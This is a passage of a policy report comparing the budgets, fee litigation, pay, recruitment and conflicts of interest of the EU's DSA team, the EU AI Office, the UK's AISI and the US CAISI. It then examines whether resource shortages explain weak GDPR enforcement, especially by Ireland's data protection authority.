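At the end of March 2026, eleven cases over the fee were pending in the EU courts, up from five a year earlier. Two concern fees set in 2023, three concern fees set in 2024 and six concern fees set in 2025. Meta and TikTok have challenged the fees set in all three years, and Google has challenged those set in the last two. Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat joined them in challenging the fees set in 2025. Stripchat is no longer a designated service, but a service that loses its designation during a year still owes a fee for part of that year.

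The only judgments so far came on September 10, 2025, when the EU's General Court annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the ground for annulment was narrow. Companies count their users in different ways, and some kept their methods confidential, so the Commission had made its own estimates with data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb. It described its method in an annex to each company's fee decision.

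The judges accepted that the Commission could use a common method and outside data. But they held that counting users is an essential part of setting the fee, so the method belonged in a delegated act. Unlike an annex to a fee decision, a delegated act requires the Commission to consult national experts first, and the European Parliament or the Council can block it.

The General Court did not question the duty to pay. It also kept the annulled decisions in effect temporarily, because immediate refunds could have left the Commission without the money to supervise platforms. Regulators have 12 months to fix the method, The Star reported, but that period starts only when the judgments become final, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) explains, and an appeal delays the start.

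The Commission appealed the judgment in Meta's case on November 20, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*, and has filed a parallel appeal in TikTok's. Both appeals appear to be pending, so the 12 months have not begun. The Commission could also fix the method before the appeals are decided. According to Newman's (2025) *Platforms to see EU Digital Services Act 'supervisory' fee rule change*, it said in May 2025, months before the judgments, that it would propose changing the fee rule by the end of June. The Commission's June 2026 cost estimate still cites only the original 2023 regulation.

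The platforms' main complaints are still undecided because the judgments avoided them, according to Tar and Newman's *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (2025). TikTok had also challenged the cap, the rule that shifts unpaid amounts to other companies, and the way the Commission counts staff costs. The newer cases raise some of the same points. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) lists group-wide profit calculations and user numbers among the companies' objections.

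These objections would affect the team's funding in different ways. A new way of counting users would change each company's share but not the total. A ruling against the group-wide cap could do more damage, because a local subsidiary may report far less profit than its parent company. If only the profit of the subsidiary that runs the service counted, caps could fall sharply, and if enough of them were low, nobody would pay part of the cost. A win for TikTok on staff costs could reduce the total directly.

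So far the lawsuits have created legal work for the Commission but haven't reduced its income. Every company paid its 2025 fee on time. The year before, only Meta was late, by eight days, and it paid interest. But the Commission has charged about €158 million in fees since 2023, and its team might have to recalculate several years of bills, which gives it a reason to be careful about permanent commitments.

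### Budgets compared

The budgets of the other bodies are harder to compare because they cover different periods and different kinds of work. The figures for AISI and the AI Office are the least certain. Transformer, using numbers from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, reported that AISI began with £100 million and the AI Office with €46.5 million. These are starting sums, not yearly budgets. Figures of £66 million a year and £360 million also circulate for AISI. They are consistent only if the £360 million covers about five and a half years, and both are unconfirmed until someone matches them to the department's accounts.

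| Body | Amount | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA team | €54.8 million | 2026 | Fees for supervising very large platforms, including €0.5 million for the 2024 deficit | European Commission |
| DSA team | €58.5 million | 2027, planned | The same supervision, before deducting the 2025 surplus | European Commission |
| AI Office | €46.5 million | Starting funds, reported in 2025 | Not broken down | Transformer |
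| AISI | £100 million | Starting funds from 2023 | Not broken down | Transformer |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2026 | The whole centre | Roll Call |
| ICO | £106.4 million | Year to March 2026 | Actual spending on all its work, including freedom of information | ICO |

The table has no figures for Ofcom or for the Irish and French data protection authorities. So it cannot show whether Ofcom's levy has raised more than the Commission's fee, or how far budgets explain differences between authorities that enforce the GDPR.

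CAISI has the smallest budget, at up to $10 million a year. At the exchange rate Transformer used, that maximum is about €8.5 million, a fifth of what the DSA team spent from fees in 2025. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the science committee of the House of Representatives unanimously advanced a bill on June 25, 2026 that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032.

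The bill would give the centre a legal basis, but an authorisation only permits spending. Congress would still have to provide the money in separate spending laws. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called $20 million insufficient for the centre's responsibilities and proposed an amendment for $100 million. He then withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman also wanted more than $20 million but put off the question to avoid endangering the bill.

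The bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too, again because the right number was unclear. If the cap survives, a larger budget could pay for computing time and contractors, but not for more of these experts.

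## Pay, contracts and recruitment

The Commission left much of its DSA staff budget unspent because recruits arrived late, and the AI Office hires under the same staff rules. An engineer with several years' experience starts there on about €60,000 a year before allowances. AISI advertises roughly twice as much for a mid-level technical job, and leading developers can pay many times more. But pay can't be the whole problem, because the AI Office went more than two years without a lead scientific adviser even though the post paid about as much as AISI's best technical jobs or more.

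### From vacancy to first day

In July 2026 the European Commission invited applications for about 40 contract posts that it expects to fill in the AI Office during 2027. The call, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), covers technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. Technology specialists would build and run model evaluations and work with lawyers on possible breaches of the AI Act.

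Applicants had until September 8 to send in a form, and they also had to register with EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office. They must be EU citizens, supply character references, and know one EU language thoroughly and a second well enough for the job. The listed conditions do not include a security clearance. The Commission stores the forms and searches them whenever a post becomes vacant. The best matches may then take a computer-based multiple-choice test and have an interview, but passing does not entitle them to an offer.

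A successful applicant is therefore unlikely to start before January 2027, almost four months after the deadline. Someone who starts at the end of that year will have waited nearly 16 months. The posts also depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment.

Applicants to the AI Security Institute (AISI) apply for a specific job. AISI's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* advertised for an engineer to secure its research systems, with a deadline of July 19, 2026. According to the institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, applicants for technical jobs usually submit a CV and short statement, take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews, one of them with the leadership.

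The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s August advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, gives the clearest order of steps. Candidates have a screening interview, then do a take-home exercise and discuss it with someone who already does the job. They then have a behavioural interview and a half-hour conversation with senior leaders. AISI reviews applications as they come in, so a strong early candidate need not wait for the deadline.

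Both advertised jobs also require Security Check (SC) clearance, for which candidates should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. The careers page gives a looser rule of thumb of at least two years' UK residence for SC and ten for the highest level of clearance.

AISI doesn't publish how long its hiring process takes. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that AI specialists are used to going from application to onboarding in one week elsewhere. AISI almost certainly takes longer, because it requires several interviews and a clearance. Its main advantage over the AI Office is that the people hiring have a particular vacancy to fill and test candidates on the work itself.

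### What the jobs pay

The Commission pays its contract agents from a fixed grid, set out in the *2025 annual update of the remuneration and pensions* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). Technology specialists and legal officers belong to the same function group, so they share a pay scale even though market pay for their skills differs greatly.

The European Defence Agency bases graduates' starting grades on experience. Those with less than five years start at grade 13, those with five to 17 years at grade 14, and those with more than 17 at grade 16 (*Remuneration*, 2025). The Commission uses the same grades, though its thresholds may differ. This system is poorly suited to hiring in machine learning, where some of the most sought-after people have only a few years' experience.

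The table treats grade 14 as mid-level and grade 16 as senior. For AISI, it uses the third and fifth of five pay levels. The euro conversions use the exchange rates in Transformer's 2025 article, about €1.14 to £1 and $1.18 to €1.

| Employer | Mid-level technical post, gross per year | Senior technical post, gross per year | Tax and allowances | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, contract agent | €60,400, or €70,100 with expatriation allowance | €77,300, or €89,700 with expatriation allowance | EU tax instead of national income tax; family allowances extra | From July 2025 |
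| AISI | £105,000–£115,000 (about €120,000–€131,000) | £145,000 (about €165,000) | UK tax; employer pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary | July and August 2026 |
| US federal government, general pay scale in Washington | $120,600 (about €102,000), the start of grade GS-13 | $195,200 (about €165,000), the ceiling of the scale | US federal and state tax | 2025 |
| Frontier developer | No separate figure | Often over $1 million, according to Transformer | Ordinary national taxes; total package, not salary alone | Autumn 2025 |

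The US row is only a guide to pay at CAISI, which is part of NIST, because NIST has its own pay bands. The table has no row for a data protection authority. Ireland's data protection authority employs civil servants on national grades, which probably leaves it little room to compete on pay for engineers.

The developer figure is the roughest. Transformer wrote that technical workers at top AI companies "can easily earn" seven-figure packages, and that a few get hundreds of millions of dollars. Those packages are at the top of the market, and a mid-level engineer may earn much less. Even so, no public body in the table pays close to seven figures. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the AI Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector.

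Tax narrows the gap between Brussels and London for junior staff. Fusion for Energy's *Remuneration* (2025), a guide from an EU agency on the same pay grid, gives net salaries for its sites in Spain, France and Germany, each adjusted for local living costs. Removing the adjustment gives a Brussels salary of about €4,220 a month, or €50,600 a year, for a new grade 13 recruit with the expatriation allowance and no family. AISI's lowest technical salary, £65,000, leaves about £48,000 (€55,000) after income tax and national insurance. The gap is smaller still because only the Brussels figure is net of pension contributions.

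There is a real pay gap for senior staff. A salary of £145,000 leaves about €101,000 after UK tax, more than the grade 16 recruit's €89,700 before any deductions.

The EU amounts have changed slightly since. According to *US Flash July 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the staff union Union Syndicale, pension contributions rose from 13.1% to 14.1% of basic salary in July 2026. The union also expected a pay rise of more than 3% at the end of the year, backdated to July, but neither change alters the comparison much.

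### How AISI pays more

AISI splits each technical salary into a base and a technical allowance. The base is similar to ordinary civil service pay, and the allowance brings the total closer to market pay. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. Across the five levels, the allowance adds between 63% and 101% to the base. Staff can spend the allowance as they like, but the employer's pension contribution applies only to the base, so the pension is smaller than the total salary suggests.

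These jobs are also outside the pay framework for the government's other digital and data staff because, AISI says, they require deep expertise in frontier AI. Unusually for a civil service, some engineers earn more than senior managers. The AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, an advertisement from before the institute changed its name, offered £81,000 to £117,800 to the person who would run recruitment. An engineer at AISI's second-highest level earns at least £125,000.

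In January 2026 the Civil Service Commission, which polices fair recruitment to the UK civil service, described how it had exempted some AISI appointments from the legal duty to hire through open competition. The exemption concerns recruitment, though it is often mistaken for a pay deal. It began with a pilot of "class approvals", which let AISI appoint a small number of people to specified kinds of job without asking about each one. AISI had to put candidates through technical and behavioural interviews and report back regularly. The Commission later raised the limit on appointments and extended the method to other organisations.

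Pay nevertheless affects who must approve an exception. Departments can approve most exceptions themselves, but according to Owen's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, the Commission must approve any appointment with a salary of £97,000 or more, or a fixed term longer than two years. Salaries at AISI's top three levels all exceed that threshold. Without a class approval, AISI would have to make a separate case for each experienced engineer it wanted to appoint without a competition.

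The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI appointments of this kind, each for 24 months, notified between April and October 2025. The appointees include software engineers, a head of alignment and a chief information security officer. Publishing their names is one safeguard against favouritism, the obvious danger of hiring without open competition.

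The AI Office has no comparable allowance. EU law sets a single pay grid for contract agents in all the institutions, whatever their profession, and a special scale for AI engineers would require changing that law or creating a new kind of post. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, told Transformer that the scales leave little flexibility to attract people from the private sector. The Commission can offer more by creating a senior post on the officials' scale, but such posts are scarce and cost far more than contract agent posts.

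### Limits other than pay

The AI Office recruits from a smaller pool because its July call is open only to EU citizens, which excludes most British and American researchers. EU rules allow exceptions, according to *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025), but they are politically risky. In 2023 the Commission chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as its chief competition economist, but she withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from French President Macron.

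AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical work and will sponsor visas, but the five-year residence rule for SC clearance limits whom it can recruit from abroad. A researcher living in California, for example, would not normally qualify for either of the jobs advertised in July and August, but could still apply for posts that do not require vetting.

The Commission also tries to balance its staff among the 27 member states. Transformer reported that this had slowed the AI Office's hiring, although Baneth doubted that any firm rule existed and suspected an unspoken political preference. The preference now seems to be at least partly written down, since the European Commission's *Legal Officer in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* (2026), a July notice for an AI Office job, refers to a list of underrepresented member states. Few Europeans are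 qualified in this specialism, so any such preference could rule out the best candidate.

Regulators also lose candidates when hiring is slow. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told Transformer that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. The strongest applicants probably drop out most often, since they have the most offers.

Location also affects recruitment. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European technology think tank, said that sought-after European specialists tend to leave for the United States or settle in cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam. Brussels has few AI employers, so it may be hard for recruits to find their next job there, or for their partners to find work. AISI's central office is in London, and staff can also work from other government offices.

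AISI has no clear advantage over the AI Office in contract length. The AI Office gives new recruits one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. AISI gave two-year contracts to the people it appointed by exception in 2025. Both arrangements suit someone taking a break from industry, but an AI Act case could easily outlast an engineer's first contract.

### The AI Office's two leadership vacancies

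When the AI Office opened on May 29, 2024, it had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) said no names were expected until that summer. Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) cited a report that Dragoș Tudorache, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, would head the safety unit, but he did not take the job.

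The post of AI safety head in the European Commission's AI Office stayed empty for about a year and a half. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported on December 19, 2025 that the Commission had chosen Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy. No later change has come to light, so he appears to be the current head. Because his background is in policy, the unit depends more on its technical staff and the scientific adviser.

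The search for that adviser took longer. The Commission first looked among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel objected in 2024, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, that the EU institutions were highly unlikely to already employ a suitable scientist, and that a weak appointment would make it harder to attract other experts. They seem to have been right about the first point. MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up* reported that the Commission found nobody suitable inside and opened the post to outsiders.

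Applications closed on December 13, 2024. Kroet reported that the Commission had received dozens by May 2025, but the post was still empty at the end of that year. The adviser is now Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford who works on proving that automated systems behave as intended. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* is undated but ties the appointment to the start of enforcement in August 2026, about 20 months after the application deadline and more than two years after the Office opened. In June, ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, had listed Abate as representing Italy on the AI Act's scientific panel, so he is presumably an Italian citizen. The EU can recruit from British universities only if the candidate holds an eligible nationality.

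Low pay is a poor explanation for this delay. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024) listed the job at grade AD13, with a basic salary of about €13,500 to €15,000 a month. Since July 2025 the official scale for that grade has started at €16,523 a month, or about €198,000 a year, which is well above AISI's £145,000 and free of national income tax. A leading scientist could still earn more at a developer, and some of the dozens of applicants may have been unsuitable. But the Commission spent months on an internal search that outsiders expected to fail, then took over a year and a half to choose from the applications it had, and higher pay would not have shortened either stage much.

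CAISI still had no leader in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026), and critics feared it might soften its findings to suit the technology industry. A permanent head with a strong reputation would find it easier to resist pressure from the industry than a temporary one.

### Whether higher pay brings better applicants

Critics of high public salaries worry that they attract people who care more about money than about the work. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) tested this in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, a randomised experiment with a Mexican federal programme that was hiring about 350 development workers for poor municipalities. Each of 106 recruitment sites advertised a monthly wage of either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos, chosen at random. Applicants then took tests of intelligence, personality and motivation.

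The higher wage drew applicants who scored better on the intelligence test, had earned more in earlier jobs and were no less inclined towards public service. It also raised the share of people who accepted an offer by about 15 percentage points. Taking applications and acceptances together, the economists estimated that a 1% rise in pay increased the supply of recruits by about 2%. People were less willing to accept jobs that were far away or in more troubled municipalities, but higher pay offset part of the difference.

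The experiment set wages at random, so it provides much stronger evidence than a comparison between AISI and the AI Office, which differ in many other ways. It also suggests that higher pay could partly make up for an unpopular location such as Brussels. The experiment did not establish whether the better-qualified recruits did better work.

The estimate doesn't apply directly to AI specialists. The experiment tested a rise of a third, but AISI's mid-level salary is about 70% above the Commission's, even when the Commission's includes the expatriation allowance. A developer may pay several times more than either. A rise of a third would lift a grade 14 salary from €60,400 to about €80,500. That would hardly attract someone with a million-dollar offer, but it might attract a university researcher or a security engineer at an ordinary company. Most of the AI Office's recruits are likely to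 come from universities and ordinary companies.

Public bodies have to offer something other than pay to attract people who could work at a leading developer. AISI offers access to several frontier models before release, ample computing power, the chance to publish and direct influence on government. Only a few employers can match that access, since a developer's staff mostly see their own company's models. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, also told Transformer that AISI's founders had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy.

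AISI has recruited some prominent people, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI. The AI Office, which pays less, attracted Simon Möller from Google, Jan Brauner from Oxford and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. A gap in pay therefore does not deter everyone, but we cannot tell from these few examples how many others declined. AISI's mission alone cannot explain its success, because it also pays well by public-sector standards.

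Keeping such people may be harder than attracting them. AISI's careers page quotes praise for the institute from Irving and Yarin Gal, whom it lists as its former chief scientist and former research director. The difference in pay could explain the moves from the AI Office to AISI in 2025, but the research or the city could explain them equally well.

### Moves between regulators and developers

Regulators need people who have worked at developers, because much of the knowledge about how companies train and test frontier models is never published. Petropoulos and Reddel note that the British and American institutes used experience at frontier companies as a measure of hiring success. Within three months of its founding, the British institute had recruited people with more than 50 years of such experience combined.

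Staff hired from industry may have friends at their old company, own shares in it or hope to go back. They may also be biased without intending it. For example, an engineer who learned at one developer what counts as a reasonable test may accept that standard too readily when assessing other developers. Regulators can require staff to sell shares and keep them off cases about former employers, but in a unit of 40 people, excluding two or three may remove most of those who understand the system.

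Moves from regulators to industry raise different concerns. A departing official knows the regulator's methods and perhaps the secrets of the new employer's rivals, and an official looking for a job may go easy on a likely employer. The prospect of a job could also make officials stricter, since a company may want to hire the investigator who was hardest to fool.

A conflict of interest can arise even without a change of job, as a British case shows. Matt Clifford chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, and used to advise the prime minister on AI. In 2026 he took a position at Anthropic while planning to remain at ARIA. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about it on September 4 (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She described the new position as a global lobbying role and called holding both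 roles "a clear conflict of interest".

Onwurah asked what assessment the government had made before it agreed, and how it would prevent commercially valuable information from ARIA's projects from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to resolve through recusal, which means stepping aside from particular decisions. That question is hard to answer for a chair, who influences an agency's priorities as well as its individual grants. The letter contains no allegation that Clifford misused information. ARIA does not regulate or test Anthropic's models, so the case bears on public trust more than on any enforcement decision.

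The EU has had a comparable dispute. Stan (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* that the EU had made Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, its AI envoy weeks after Siemens helped to roll back parts of the AI Act. Critics said the appointment gave industry lobbyists influence over policy. The AI Office, not the envoy, enforces the Act.

Stricter rules on later jobs would reduce these risks, but they would also make recruitment harder. Former EU staff must already tell their institution about new jobs for two years after they leave, and it can restrict or forbid work that conflicts with its interests. This is a small burden for permanent officials, but contract agents have to leave after six years at most, and many of the obvious next employers for a specialist in frontier models are companies that the AI Office supervises. A long ban on joining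 those companies might deter the best candidates unless it came with longer contracts or paid leave.

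## How capacity shaped data protection enforcement

Europe's data protection authorities differ widely in money and staff, so their records under the GDPR are a good test of whether shortages explain weak enforcement. A lack of staff and technical skill clearly slowed complaint handling and left many authorities little time to start their own investigations. It explains much less about Ireland's handling of the largest technology companies, which is the most criticised part of the record.

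### Where a cross-border case waits

On September 21, 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Google €403 million over its use of location data. The inquiry began in February 2020, after several European consumer organisations complained (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026) dates the earliest complaints to 2018. The inquiry covered Google's conduct only up to February 4, 2020, so the decision concerned practices more than six and a half years old, some of which Google had already changed.

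A complaint like this usually starts with the authority in the complainant's country, which checks it and passes it to the lead authority. Europe's authorities together receive more than 100,000 complaints a year, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), and the GDPR obliges them to handle every one, even the trivial ones. Most of these complaints have nothing to do with large platforms, but they take up the same staff's time.

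Ireland's backlog of data protection cases grew quickly in 2025. Its authority received 16,160 new cases from individuals, up 45% from the year before, and concluded 11,734, up 12%, according to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*. New cases exceeded concluded ones by about 4,400, compared with about 700 in 2024.

The lead authority then has to find out what the company did. For Google, that meant establishing how three features collected location data, what the company told users and how long it kept the data. Technical staff are scarcest at this stage, and a company under investigation can slow them down, because in many member states it has no legal duty to cooperate.

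When the lead authority reaches a view, it sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. Until then, those authorities can normally do little but wait. An urgency procedure lets them take provisional measures, but only five authorities had used it by the time of the Commission's report. By November 2023, lead authorities had sent about 1,500 drafts, compared with almost 2,400 case entries in the shared register.

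The other authorities may object to a draft. They reported 289 formal objections, 101 of them from German authorities. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the heads of the national authorities, issues a binding decision. It had done so only nine times, but those cases included some of the largest, and each time it told the lead authority to change its draft. In the dispute over WhatsApp, the Irish authority had wanted a much lower fine than the €225 million it eventually imposed, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin.

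The Google announcement thanks the other authorities for their cooperation and mentions no dispute, so most of the six years and seven months probably passed in Dublin before the draft went out. There is no public breakdown of how much of that time went on technical work, legal drafting or waiting for Google's answers.

Delays can continue after a regulator's final decision. In Ireland, a court must confirm a fine before the company has to pay it. The Irish authority has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Court cases can also send work back to the regulator. The authority fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, and in June 2026 it was reconsidering its ban on the company's data transfers because of a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission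 reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

More investigators would shorten the intake queue and speed up fact-finding. They would have less effect on how long other authorities take to respond, and very little on how long a case spends in court.

### What surveys of the authorities found

The best-known count of technical staff comes from Brave, whose web browser competes with Google's. For its report *Europe’s governments are failing the GDPR* (2020), Johnny Ryan and Alan Toner asked each authority how many full-time-equivalent staff with a technical background worked on investigation or enforcement. They excluded people who maintained the authority's own computers but included those in technology policy, research and certification, so the count probably overstates the number of investigators.

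Data protection authorities in 28 countries had 305 specialists between them, counting unfilled posts. Only six national authorities had more than ten, and Greece's passed ten only by counting five recruits whose start the pandemic had delayed. Seven had two or fewer. Half of the 28 national authorities had yearly budgets of €5 million or less.

Brave blamed governments and concluded that authorities hesitated to confront large companies because they could not afford to defend their decisions in court. The survey supports the claim that specialists were few, but it cannot show that authorities hesitated, because it counted staff and budgets and did not examine dropped cases.

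The European Commission found that all but two authorities gained staff between 2020 and 2024, with increases of more than 25% in 14 countries. Ireland's increase was the largest, at 79%. But budget figures for 2022, which Ryan later published, show that 15 of the 27 EU countries still gave their national authority €5 million or less.

Technical staff seem to have grown more slowly at first. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, reported that 9.7% of the authorities' 3,014 staff were technology specialists (ICCL, 2021), which works out at about 290 people. Brave had counted 305 a year earlier, but that included 22 in Britain, so the number elsewhere had barely changed.

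The EDPB has surveyed the authorities on whether they had enough money and staff. In 2021, only 18% said their budget was sufficient and 14% said the same of their staffing, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The trade publication Compliance Week reports that Austria, Hungary, Liechtenstein and Cyprus were the only four of 29 satisfied with their resources. A year later Austria reported a shortage too, because complaints had risen sharply.

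These answers should be treated with some caution. A committee of the European Parliament had requested the 2021 survey, according to Luxembourg's authority, CNPD (2021), and a public body that tells legislators it has enough money is unlikely to get more. By the time of the Commission's 2024 report, after several years of hiring, the number of authorities satisfied with their staffing had risen only from four to five. This is probably partly because the work had grown as fast as the staff and partly because most authorities will always say they need more people.

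Harder evidence comes from the gap between posts and people. The EDPB's *Overview on resources made available by Member States* (2022) counts approved posts, which can far exceed the number of staff at work:

- Italian law provided for 200 posts at the national authority, but only 139 people worked there.
- The Dutch authority had 167 staff and was supposed to reach 212 that year.
- Estonia had filled only 16 posts because it lacked money, and more than 30% of its staff had left in each of the past two years or so.

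Italy's data protection authority had posts it still had to fill, while Estonia's could not afford to fill its own. A larger budget would have helped Estonia's authority at once, but Italy's would also have needed to recruit faster. The Commission's DSA team later had the same problem as Italy's authority, with money for staff who had not yet arrived.

*GDPR in practice* (2024), a report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), gives the most detailed account of what a shortage does inside an authority. It draws on interviews with 70 people at the authorities of all 27 member states, held between June 2022 and June 2023. At most authorities, FRA separately interviewed the head, an official in charge of cooperation and an official in charge of complaints or investigations. The interviews were confidential and FRA did not check the statements, so they are evidence of how the work looked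 to those doing it.

Many interviewees said their authorities put complaints first because the law obliges them to answer complaints but lets them postpone investigations that nobody has asked for. Officials in several countries said this had led them to open fewer investigations on their own initiative. These investigations matter because people rarely complain about data practices they cannot see. Two authorities had the resources to investigate only in the capital city, and at least five found cross-border cases too complex and demanding.

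Interviewees in almost ten countries said they had too few computing experts, and at least eight authorities had trained such experts and then lost them to private companies. An authority that keeps losing experts pays for training repeatedly and still has few people experienced enough for a large case.

At two authorities, legal officers said they could not open certain investigations for lack of resources, while their managers thought resources were sufficient. An outsider would find it hard to tell who was right. A manager's decision about priorities can feel like a shortage to the person who has to carry it out.

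Denmark's experience also suggests that poor organisation may explain some of the delays attributed to staff shortages. Its authority mapped its working methods, removed unnecessary steps and cut processing times from between two and four years in 2015 to less than one year in 2022. However, the Danish authority leads few cases against large technology companies such as Google, and these are harder to streamline than routine complaints.

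The pressure has not eased since FRA's interviews, at least in Ireland, where new cases rose 45% after the largest staff increase in the EU.

### The argument that Ireland had enough money

Three years after blaming governments for underfunding the authorities, Ryan (2023) argued in *5 years*, a report for ICCL, that lack of funding did "not appear to be the primary cause" of weak enforcement. The combined budget of the authorities in the European Economic Area had doubled since 2016, to €337.6 million. Ireland's had risen from €4.7 million to €23 million and was among the five largest. Yet by early 2023 the Irish authority had completed only eight cross-border investigations.

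In a report covering 41 authorities, ICCL (2021) said that Spain's had produced ten times as many draft decisions as Ireland's on a much smaller budget. It also calculated that Ireland's authority had not yet resolved 98% of the major cases referred to it.

In ICCL's *5 years* (2023), Ryan calculated that the EDPB had overruled 75% of the draft decisions Ireland had circulated, each time demanding tougher action. The report's web page corrects this to 67%, because the Board had since added one decision to its register. The correction implies that the Board overruled six decisions out of nine. With so few cases, a single decision changes the percentage a great deal, but the Board had overruled only one decision from all other countries' authorities combined.

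A shortage of staff would explain why an authority is late, but not so well why its peers repeatedly find its drafts too lenient. An authority might settle for less because it fears an expensive appeal, as Brave suggested, but Ireland's budget had almost quintupled by then. A more cautious reading of the law, or a preference for dialogue with companies, better explains the overruled drafts.

Ireland's use of amicable resolution is more ambiguous. In this process, the company satisfies the complainant and the authority closes the case without a full investigation. By September 2022 the authority had concluded 83% of its cross-border complaints this way, and 87% of all its cross-border complaints concerned the same eight companies. Ryan considers the practice contrary to EDPB guidelines when a company offends repeatedly. But it saves a lot of staff time, so an overstretched authority would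 have as much reason to use it as a timid one.

In its defence, the Irish authority closes the typical complaint within three months, one of the shortest times in the EU. It also leads the cases against Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, which have the means to contest every step. Almost every other authority has a stake in those cases and may object to the Irish draft decisions. Few other authorities have had to defend draft decisions on such companies.

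Its fines have also been by far the largest in Europe. It had imposed €2.8 billion of the €4.2 billion in GDPR fines counted in the Commission's 2024 report, and its total has since grown to about €4.5 billion. The largest fine, €1.2 billion against Meta, came in May 2023, a week after ICCL published its report.

That record supports the Irish authority less than it seems to. The EDPB had ordered it to fine Meta, which the authority had not proposed. A few cases also dominate the totals. In 2025 the authority completed four large inquiries with fines totalling €530.77 million, of which TikTok's fine was €530 million. The size of a fine depends mostly on the company's turnover, so the total reflects which companies have headquarters in Dublin more than how hard the authority works.

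### Resources and results compared

Money and output are only loosely connected across the countries in the table. The figures for budgets and cross-border decisions come from Ryan, those for specialists and lead cases from Brave, and those for corrective measures and fines from the European Commission. Corrective measures are fines, reprimands, warnings and orders to comply, including those in purely national cases. A dash means the Commission did not list the country in that ranking.

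| Country | Budget, 2022 | Technical specialists, 2020 | Cross-border cases led, early 2020 | Final cross-border decisions, 2018–2022 | Corrective measures, 2022 | Total fines by the 2024 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (all authorities) | €104.2 million | 101 | 92 | 60 | 3,261 | – |
| Italy | €44.6 million | 8 | 16 | 1 | – | €197 million |
| Netherlands | €28.3 million | 4 | 45 | 4 | 17 | – |
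| France | €24.3 million | 28 | 64 | 54 | – | €131 million |
| Ireland | €23.0 million | 21 | 127 | 8 | – | €2.8 billion |
| Spain | €16.9 million | 36 | 41 | 10 | 774 | – |
| Luxembourg | €7.9 million | 6 | 87 | 30 | 22 | €746 million |
| Estonia | €0.9 million | 2 | 10 | 19 | 332 | €0.2 million |

Money does not appear to have been the main limit on enforcement. The Dutch authority had about 30 times the budget of the Estonian one but took 17 corrective measures in 2022, compared with Estonia's 332. The two may have been doing different work, since an authority can issue hundreds of reprimands in the time that one large investigation takes. Even so, the Dutch authority also completed fewer cross-border decisions.

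France and Ireland are a fairer comparison. They had almost the same budget and similar numbers of specialists. Ireland led twice as many cases, but France finished nearly seven times as many. Ireland's heavier caseload could explain some of that gap, and the greater difficulty of its cases could explain more, but together they are unlikely to explain all of it. Luxembourg's record supports this, since it completed 30 decisions with 87 cases, only six specialists and a third of Ireland's budget.

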